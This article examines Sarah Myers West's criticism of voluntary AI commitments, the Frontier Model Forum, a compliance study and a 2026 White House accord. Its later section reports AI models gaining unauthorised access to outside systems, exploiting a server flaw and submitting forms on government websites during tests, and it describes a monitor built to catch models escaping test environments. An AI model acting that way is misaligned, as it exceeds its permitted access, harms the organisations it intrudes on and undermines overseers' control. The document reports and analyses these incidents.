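# Sarah Myers West on Voluntary Commitments and Industry Self-Regulation in AI

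## Who is Sarah Myers West, and what did AI companies promise in 2023?

Sarah Myers West researches the political economy of the technology industry and is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US non-profit policy research organisation. She criticises self-regulation in artificial intelligence, in which companies write, apply and check their own rules and face no legal penalty for breaking them. Much of her argument concerns eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust that seven AI companies made to the White House on 21 July 2023.

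### West and the AI Now Institute

West earned her doctorate in communication at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School. In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026), written for a US Senate committee, she says she studied the political economy of the technology industry there, which means roughly how money, ownership and law shape what the industry builds. *Data Capitalism* (2019), an article from this line of work, traces the history of commercial tracking online back to the aftermath of the dotcom bubble, when technology companies needed a new business model for online commerce. They settled on advertising that drew on user data, and West argues that this produced an environment in which every action leaves traces for companies to collect. Her Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Sarah Myers West*, lists *Tracing Code*, her book on the origins of commercial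 tracking, as forthcoming from the University of California Press.

She has also worked inside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) reported that Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, hired three researchers from New York University in November 2021. They were West, Amba Kak and Meredith Whittaker, all from AI Now, which was then based at the university. West became a Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence and joined what the FTC called an informal AI Strategy Group, which advised policy staff across the agency. By the summer of 2023, when the companies made their promises, she was AI Now's managing director. She and Kak now lead it together.

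The AI Now Institute was founded in 2017 and has been independent since mid-2022. It says it targets commercial surveillance, the consolidation of power in very few companies and a lack of public accountability. Foundations fund its work, and it takes no corporate donations. Its staff publish reports, testify before legislatures and build coalitions. In July 2025, for instance, AI Now helped launch a "People's AI Action Plan" to counter the Trump administration's plan, and West said over 100 organisations backed the People's plan.

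Kak and West sometimes issue joint statements and sometimes speak alone. Kak testified in May 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. West appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026 to discuss the debt behind new data centres, the rise in household electricity prices near them, and federal support for AI firms, which she described as a bailout already under way. She attributes these risks to "skewed market incentives" inside a few dominant companies, which she says have shaped the technology. She had given a similar explanation of online advertising.

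### The eight commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI came to the White House in July 2023. A White House fact sheet summarised each of their promises in a sentence or two. The full text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), is more detailed and in places narrower. Some of the eight promises are much easier than others for people outside a company to verify.

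The first is to red-team new models, which means testing them by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm. For every major public release, a company is to develop a testing regime that draws on independent specialists as well as its own staff. The testers are to check whether the model lowers the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helps people find or exploit software flaws, can control physical systems or copy itself, and shows bias. The companies also promised to publish their procedures, so an outsider can learn that some testing took place. It is much harder to know how thorough the testing was, because the signatories set no minimum effort and did not define what result counts as failure. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that nothing in the text ties the test results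 to the decision to release, and that it is unclear whether outside experts get to test the final model or an earlier version that may still change in training.

Second, the companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The concrete commitment is to set up or join a forum for shared standards. Anyone can check whether a company belongs to a forum, but outsiders mostly can't see what members tell each other there. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might at least ease researchers' worry that antitrust law could limit rivals' cooperation on safety.

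The third promise is to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The companies promised to keep unreleased weights in a secure environment, restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. This promise is the hardest of the eight for outsiders to verify. A theft that became public would reveal a failure, but the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security.

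The fourth promise is to reward outsiders who report flaws. A company can offer bounties or prizes, or extend an existing bug bounty programme to its AI systems. It is easy to check whether a company has done this, because it has to publicise a bounty to attract reports. But the bounty doesn't show whether the company repairs the flaws. The fact sheet refers to problems being "found and fixed quickly", while the full text only commits companies to encouraging their disclosure.

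The fifth promise is to help people recognise audio and visual material made by AI. Companies are to develop watermarks (signals embedded in the content) or provenance data (a record of where it came from), along with tools that let people outside the company test whether an item came from its system. The promise has wide exceptions. It leaves out the default voices of AI assistants and anything readily distinguishable from reality. It also applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, and there is no deadline for developing one. Written text is not covered, although the fact sheet refers simply to "content".

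The sixth promise, public reporting, is probably the easiest to check. Companies promised to publish a report with each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. Readers can see whether the report exists and covers these subjects. Its accuracy is harder to judge, and companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if they think publishing them would be irresponsible.

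The last two promises are loose. In the seventh, companies promise to prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy, and "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children. An outsider could count published papers or staff, but has no way to measure whether a company has "prioritised" this research. In the eighth, companies promise to support the development of AI that helps with problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and to back training for students and workers. Almost any large AI company could probably point to something of the kind. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, listed this promise simply as "greater deployment of advanced AI systems" in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

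### Scope, enforcement and later signatories

A clause near the top of the text narrows most of these promises. Those that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So the promises on testing, weights, bounties, watermarks and reports did not cover the leading products already on the market. The limit does not apply to the promises on information sharing and societal research, because they mention no particular models.

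The word "current" is also slightly ambiguous. If it means July 2023, as the list of named models suggests, then nearly every leading model since then is covered. If the frontier moves with the industry, the commitments don't require a company to test or report on a new model that is only the second best in the world.

The text provides for no monitor or penalty. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted that some of the commitments call for third-party oversight but do not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Critics soon called the promises unenforceable.

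The Biden administration did not offer the commitments as a replacement for law. The full text calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies say they intend to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. O'Brien and Miller reported that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, one of the signatories, also declared support that day for a licensing regime for highly capable models.

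On 12 September 2023 eight more companies made the same promises: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". "Government action" is a little broader than legislation, since the administration was preparing an executive order as well as pursuing bills in Congress.

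### The Frontier Model Forum

Four of the seven signatories, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the July announcement in which they had promised to establish or join such a forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, gives four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a "strong commitment" to their safety and were willing to join in the forum's work.

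Those conditions have since become more specific. Under Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must show that it reviews safety throughout a model's life and that these reviews may delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. In 2023, a frontier model meant one that exceeded the most advanced existing models, which read literally would exclude everything already released. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

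Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024, and these six firms made up its board at the end of 2025. Inflection, the seventh original signatory, was not among them. Members' fees fund the organisation, which had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year and says it does not lobby.

The Forum also helps finance outside research. In late 2023, its founders and several philanthropic donors created the $12 million AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grantee, SecureBio, used its grant to build a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The Meridian Institute first ran the fund, but the Forum has managed it directly since the institute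 announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information in three categories: flaws in their models, such as ways around the safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate the models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's other output is mostly guidance. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists papers from 2026 on security for AI agents, incident reporting, and the risks of combining agents with biological design tools, as well as testimony to a House subcommittee in June. The Forum's current mandates cover best practices and standards, the science of safety, and information sharing, focusing on severe dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks.

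Three of the founders have also been planning a separate body. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers and investment firms, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The companies meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the organisation by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

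### Company safety frameworks

The guidelines that Forum members must publish are closely related to what is known in the field as a company safety framework, a developer's published policy on which tests its models must pass and which safeguards they need as they grow more capable. The Forum calls this a "frontier AI framework", and the subjects of its technical reports give a fair idea of how one works. The developer identifies a severe risk, such as help with making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold, the level of capability at which the danger becomes serious. It then tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer has to add safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights or stronger barriers to misuse, and may have to hold the model back until they are in place. Some developers ask outsiders to review the tests or the safeguards.

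A framework can therefore state a consequence for a bad test result, which the 2023 commitments do not. It usually covers fewer subjects, however. The Forum describes frameworks as a tool for the most severe risks, whereas the White House text also covers watermarks, bias and privacy.

The July 2023 signatories all made the same commitments to a government, which published the text, and they said how long they intended the commitments to last. A company, by contrast, writes its framework for itself. It chooses the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and, unless a law prevents it, can rewrite the policy when it likes. Rival firms may set different thresholds for the same danger, so a model that triggers extra safeguards at one company might not do so at another.

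## Why does West say voluntary commitments cannot replace regulation?

On 10 August 2023, three weeks after the companies went to the White House, West said that "voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable regulation". She has given her reasons in short statements, interviews and co-written articles, some of them from before the July announcement. Her reasons concern the technology industry's record, the pressure to release products quickly, the kinds of regulation companies ask for, and the time that consultation takes away from lawmaking.

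Other people made some of the best-known remarks in this dispute. Kak, then AI Now's executive director, gave the institute's reaction on 21 July. West's line comes from a press release by Accountable Tech (2023), a campaign group, announcing the AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), a policy framework that the two groups produced with the Electronic Privacy Information Center. West does not appear to have commented publicly on the Frontier Model Forum by name, but her general objection to companies writing their own rules applies to it.

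### The industry's record

In the August press release, West said the lesson comes from "the past decade of tech-enabled crises", without listing them. In an interview that month, excerpted on the AI Now Institute's website, she said the evidence makes it clear that "self-regulatory approaches don't work". This is a much stronger claim than the one in the press release, because voluntary commitments can do some good and still be a poor substitute for law.

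The joint framework offers some evidence from companies that had made voluntary moves on AI ethics but later cut their ethics teams, ignored warnings from their own staff and disclosed less about their models as competition grew. A 2023 AI Now Institute essay on audits gives the example of Microsoft, which laid off its entire AI ethics and society team in March of that year, four months before it signed the White House commitments.

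Wildeford, who largely defends voluntary commitments, gives a later example in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a newsletter essay from early 2025. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised to stop developing AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that suggested a change of course, and in 2025 it withdrew the promise, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but Google made the decision alone and faced few immediate consequences.

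Wildeford's main counterexample is aviation. Early airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and these later became the foundation of federal regulation. This is a fair reply to the claim that self-regulation doesn't work, because the voluntary standards were apparently useful. But it does little to weaken West's narrower claim that voluntary commitments cannot replace regulation, because binding rules followed. Wildeford also notes that aviation had decades to make this transition and that AI developers may not get a second chance after a catastrophic failure.

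West's own evidence that regulation works is more modest. In May 2023 remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, she cited local bans on facial recognition as effective "regulatory friction." A ban on one use of a technology is easier to enforce than a duty to test a general-purpose model thoroughly, so the bans are only limited evidence that such a duty would work.

### Incentives

In her August statement, West also accused companies of harming the public by putting AI systems into wide commercial use before they were ready. She asked for interventions that would "change the incentive structure". She had made a similar point in May, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the Senate to regulate AI. According to the AI Now Institute's press list, she told the *New York Times* it was an "irony" that the people voicing concern about harm were rapidly releasing the system responsible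 for it.

Wildeford uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why competition leads companies to break promises they made sincerely. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by breaking an agreement, although everyone would be better off if all kept it. If every developer tests carefully, they all benefit from lower risk and greater public trust. But a developer that cuts corners while its rivals don't can release sooner and spend less. The rivals know this, so even a company that would prefer to be careful comes under pressure to cut corners too. A legal penalty makes cutting corners more expensive for all of them.

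Kak's reaction on 21 July, which the AI Now Institute also excerpted, was about what companies are willing to promise. She called the list "comfortable to business as usual". She thought a wider public debate would raise issues that companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit to", because these might affect their business models. She gave competition and discriminatory effects as examples of what the list left out. She was right about competition, which none of the eight promises addresses. She overstated the gap on discrimination a little, since the companies had agreed to test new models for bias and to report on fairness. It is harder to answer her complaint that they offered more research on privacy and bias when plenty already existed and accountability was missing.

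If West and Kak are right about incentives, companies should do fairly well at keeping promises that serve their financial interests and worse at keeping those that delay a release or expose them to criticism. For example, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a collection of comments from a Washington think tank, Tim Fist noted that developers already had a financial reason to protect model weights, because training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars.

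### Penalties for a broken promise

A voluntary commitment may still have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, argued that the promised tests and public reports would produce documents the FTC could use as evidence against AI companies. A company that tells the public it tests its major models, and then doesn't, may also be deceiving consumers.

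The FTC has some powerful remedies. The Zero Trust framework notes that it had already forced companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. But a deception case requires a statement definite enough to be false, and phrases in the July text such as "work toward" and "commit generally" would be hard to prove false. The promise to publish a report with each significant new model is a better basis for a case, but a company that openly withdrew it would no longer be misleading anyone.

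The route also depends on an agency willing to use it. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, June 2025) noted that the Trump administration had fired two Democratic FTC commissioners with a strong record on technology enforcement. The commissioners sued, arguing that their removal was unlawful.

Wildeford describes another possible penalty, through negligence law. When deciding whether a company took reasonable care, courts often look at what similar companies do. If most developers red-team their models because they promised to, a developer that skips the testing will find it harder to defend itself after an accident, even if it never signed a commitment. But a negligence suit comes after someone has been harmed. The Zero Trust groups object to this because it leaves injured people to hold companies to account.

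Both routes give the promises some value that West's statements leave out. They also partly support her argument, because the promises get their force from law that exists independently of them.

### Regulation for future products

In her August 2023 interview, West urged people to look at the "very delicate phrasing" of OpenAI's calls for regulation. "There's always a qualifier," she said. The company wanted rules for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, or for models above a certain threshold. Those rules would not cover anything it already had in commercial use.

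The July commitments also had such a qualifier, since most of them applied only to models beyond the existing frontier. Fist gave a practical reason for leaving out narrow-purpose systems, which is that so many companies can build them that getting promises from all the relevant ones would be nearly impossible. Most of the organisations able to build frontier models were already among the seven signatories. A threshold can protect existing products, but it can also be a sensible way to choose whom to regulate. A fixed threshold will also cover more products each year as models improve.

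In their 2025 article, West and her colleagues recalled that several technology companies had opposed regulation of facial recognition and then, in 2019, began to say they supported it. Washington state eventually passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of the ban on police use that many campaigners wanted. West and her colleagues feared that a federal AI law requiring only basic disclosures would do similar damage if it also stopped states from passing stricter rules.

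They also noted that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a safety provision in SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI. The AI Now Institute has made the same complaint about the wider industry, much of which fought the bill although it covered only a very narrow class of advanced models. This is good evidence that companies can support regulation in general and then oppose a specific bill. It fits less well with the idea that they welcome rules for future models as a harmless distraction, because they would then have had little reason to fight SB 1047.

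The companies' more recent proposals allow a better test. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of five developers in November 2026, though the Microsoft entry is based on a 2023 paper.

| Company | Government's role before a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models and can block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
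| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded, government-supervised body before a "significantly more capable" release | Annual audits by established firms |
| Meta | No review before release, but companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training | No mention of external audits |
| Microsoft | A new regulator licenses models for deployment and data centres for training | Testing as part of licensing |
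| OpenAI | An existing federal centre becomes the main testing body; no position on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits, which every state law should require |

The companies still qualify which models they mean. Anthropic refers to frontier models and Google to significantly more capable ones. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's June 2026 federal blueprint proposed how to govern the "most capable" systems. A condition on new releases also does not affect products already on sale.

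But "always" is now too strong. OpenAI wants states to take the lead on child safety, energy and education, and child safety, at least, concerns chatbots that people use today. Anthropic's proposal would let a government agency stop its next model, a large concession from a company that earns its money by releasing models. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic also opposes federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, unless the federal law at least meets the standards in Anthropic's own proposal. This partly addresses the fear in the 2025 article, though it still makes a company's document the benchmark.

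West has also objected to the industry's emphasis on future dangers. In May 2023 she said that "fear-mongering about future AI harms" could distract from what governments can do about present ones. The Zero Trust framework goes further and accuses industry leaders of playing up human extinction and praising slow-moving proposals while delaying accountability. Anthropic's 2026 proposal, however, cites catastrophic harm to justify the power to block a release, so in this case talk of future danger has led to a demand for stronger government powers. West's concern about priorities still applies, because an agency with that power could stop a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but not one whose only fault was discriminating against job applicants.

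### Delay

In June 2023, West told the *Washington Post* that executives such as Google's Eric Schmidt were encouraging the belief that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand. According to another AI Now Institute press list, she called this "a convenient narrative" because it moves accountability from elected representatives to the industry that benefits.

That autumn, a bipartisan group of senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". More than 150 experts from industry, universities and civil society took part in the process, according to Miller and Hendrix (2024) in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. The senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI as soon as possible but proposed no specific regulation, leaving that to the Senate's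 committees, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*.

In a joint statement, Kak and Myers West said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that Congress already had plenty of evidence and ideas, and that the forums diverted the momentum for regulation into a private process that industry dominated. They added that proposals could not substitute for enforceable law and that "these companies certainly know the difference". West repeated the point in a podcast transcribed in Hendrix's (2024) *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, saying "it's not time for another framework". By then, she and other campaigners had compiled a "shadow report" of research that she thought the senators could have used from the first day.

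The complaint applies to both the forums and voluntary commitments, since each can look like progress during a period when Congress might otherwise pass a law. Schumer said that AI changes too quickly to regulate easily, and that the senators "didn't want to rush this". Showing that the forums delayed legislation would require knowing what Congress would have done without them. Lazzaro noted that many AI bills had stalled in committee, so perhaps Congress would have passed nothing. Yet on the day the roadmap appeared, a Senate committee approved three bills on deceptive AI in elections, and the European Union had adopted a comprehensive AI law earlier that year.

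Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that companies can make a promise within weeks, while a bill may take years and then face a challenge in court. Nonnecke gave the example of a Maryland law that required online platforms to publish information about political advertisements. A court struck it down because it compelled speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Courts might also strike down a law that forced AI companies to open their models and data to outsiders, whereas voluntary disclosure avoids this problem. West's preferred way to act quickly in 2023 was to start with existing laws, which also requires no new vote.

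The other defence is that promises can help lead to law. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Paul Scharre of CNAS called the July promises a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) wanted deadlines, independent audits and consequences for failure, but still thought legislation was necessary. These writers share West's goal of regulation but, unlike her, they expect the promises to help. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the promises would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

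Three years later, federal policy still relied on promises. After President Trump met AI executives in September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework. One would expect this from West's argument, but a deadlocked Congress would have produced the same result. Some defenders of self-regulation also don't see it as just a step towards law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the new document as a path towards a self-regulation standard, but noted that it left questions unanswered.

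### Audits paid for by industry

The Zero Trust framework extends the case against self-regulation to some forms of binding regulation. It predicts that any regime will fail if it "outsources key aspects of the process to industry". It particularly criticizes rules that rely on audits by a company's own staff (first-party audits) or by a contractor the company hires (second-party audits). It argues that such rules strengthen the largest companies, overburden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

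AI Now's 2023 essay on audits explains that an auditor has to measure a system against some standard, and that there was no agreement on which harms count or how to measure them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", a phrase so broad that the auditor can concentrate on whatever threatens the company least. The consultancy Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods to fill the gap. The essay contrasts such audits with regulators' investigations of specific breaches, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the algorithms of the travel site Trivago.

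West's own objection, from May 2023, also covers independent auditors. She was disappointed by the emphasis on audits in Schumer's early plans because poorly funded third parties would have to police companies worth billions. She called this "a fairly weak foundation". She and her institute object to making audits the main safeguard, but they do not reject audits altogether. The framework calls for annual independent audits with full access to data, and the essay credits outside investigations such as Gender Shades, a study of bias in facial analysis software, with drawing public attention to harm.

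That objection applies directly to Google's 2026 proposal, under which auditors would at first check whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with a weak process could pass. Anthropic's plan to assign assessors at random addresses one of the concerns, because a developer could no longer choose a lenient one. The assessors would still need a clear standard for how much risk is too much, and enough money and staff to apply it.

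## Did the companies keep their promises, and does the 2026 accord improve on them?

By the summer of 2024, 16 companies had made the White House commitments, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive outside check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored each company on what it had published about its own conduct, and the average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

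### How the study scored the companies

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a promise, so Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the wording of the text, two to seven per commitment. For each indicator, a company gets one point if its public documents show that it did what the indicator requires, and zero otherwise. Scoring 16 companies this way took 480 decisions.

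They accepted only material that the company had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts, bounty rules and safety frameworks. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. They collected documents by hand and then used an AI search tool to look for any they had missed. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model. Two of the four authors scored every item independently and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole group settled the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

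Anthropic scored 67% on the promise to protect model weights, earning points on two of the three indicators. The first is whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, with controls that protect the weights in particular. General cybersecurity doesn't count. Anthropic got this point because it had published plans for such controls, including some that require two people to act together. It got the second point, for a programme to detect insider threats, because its safety framework mentioned one. The third indicator is whether the company limits access to the weights to staff who need it for their work. Anthropic got no point here because the framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention access to weights.

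OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67%, but they got their points for a secure environment and limits on access. Most companies scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference, because the score tables give it full marks while the text lists it among 11 companies with zero. The overall average is about 53% either way.

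### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Anthropic may well have restricted access to its weights without describing the restriction in the right terms. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their compliance, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. Meta's zero is even weaker evidence of a broken promise, because the promise covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta's flagship in the study was Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download.

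A zero for the bounty promise is more informative, because companies have to publicise their bounties. Yet the average score was 34%, and eight companies scored nothing. Some of them probably had no bounty covering their AI systems. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for its bug bounty programme but did not specify that it covered AI, so Wang and colleagues did not give it the point.

Some of the high scores are generous. Watermarking has the highest average, 92%, partly because half the companies did not make audio or visual models and passed by default. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

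The section on public reporting is a fairer test of the argument that companies keep the promises that suit them. The companies had promised to publish all of this information, so confidentiality is a poor excuse for omitting any of it. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five published safety evaluations that met the standard, and only five published adequate results from adversarial testing. These results fit West's argument about incentives, although safety testing also costs more than writing a product description.

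The study cannot show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. A company might have published the same report or run the same tests without signing the White House commitments. Finding out would require comparing its conduct before and after it signed, or with that of a similar company that didn't sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's role in the industry and require each company to report publicly on what it has done.

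### The Frontier Model Forum and the early signatories

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%.

These are nearly the same comparison, because every Forum member had signed in July 2023 and Inflection was the only July signatory outside the Forum. Inflection scored 37%, which might suggest that membership matters more than signing early, but it is a single company and much smaller than Google or Microsoft.

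Forum membership also raises a company's score directly. Two of the 30 indicators concern sharing private information about risks, and Wang and colleagues awarded those points largely for belonging to the Forum. Without them, members average about 73% and the other companies 42%, so these two indicators explain only a little of the gap.

The Forum may have helped its members in other ways. It publishes guidance on safety frameworks and requires members to publish their own guidelines, which gives researchers more to score. But Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, seven months before the study's cut-off, and firms with large safety teams were probably more willing to join. Several companies outside the Forum, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly build products for businesses or governments, and some of the promises fit them badly. Size and type of business probably explain more of the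 gap than membership does.

### Safeguards and disclosure since 2025

Company safety frameworks have continued to affect what developers do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter level of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. That level makes it harder to steal the model's weights and to misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these measures and described the step as precautionary. Because the policy was its own, the company could act before the evidence was conclusive, but no law required it to act and nobody outside could have compelled it to.

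The incidents of 2026 show the limits of this arrangement. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth case from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

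Only Anthropic could have run that search, and it disclosed an error that it might have kept private. But it took about seven months to find the January case, and found it while preparing to let an outsider look at its records. Regular outside access might have revealed the case sooner.

A second report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on 9 October. It describes four kinds of behaviour, including exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It left the organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It judged the real-world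 impact to be minimal.

Readers can do little to check that judgement, because the report does not name the organisations or describe the cases in full. When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides how hard to look for incidents, which ones are serious and how soon to tell the people affected.

The public sometimes learns about a problem only through a leak. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI faces a class action over the hack, and the claimants argue that it cannot use the system's autonomy as a defense.

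Anthropic has since tightened its controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of its standard test environment to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had made use of several configuration mistakes.

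### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, after this run of incidents, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump published as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is called SpaceX in later White House statements. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023 and scored well in the compliance study, did not sign the accord.

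*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord's four layers of control. First, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not break into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

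The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless. The accord creates no new legal duty and sets no penalty.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, 16 in the end | Six companies |
| Models | Mostly new models beyond the existing frontier | Frontier models, during both training and deployment |
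| Subjects | Dangerous capabilities, security, AI-made media, bias, privacy and social benefits | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems |
| Checks on the company | None specified | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| Public reports | One for each significant new model | None among the four layers |
| Penalty | None | None |

The 2026 accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments. It does not name discrimination or privacy as risks, and Kak already thought the 2023 list handled those poorly. But the accord does apply while a company is still training a model. The 2023 promise on red-teaming applied to major public releases, so it would have done little about a model that broke into someone's system during an internal test.

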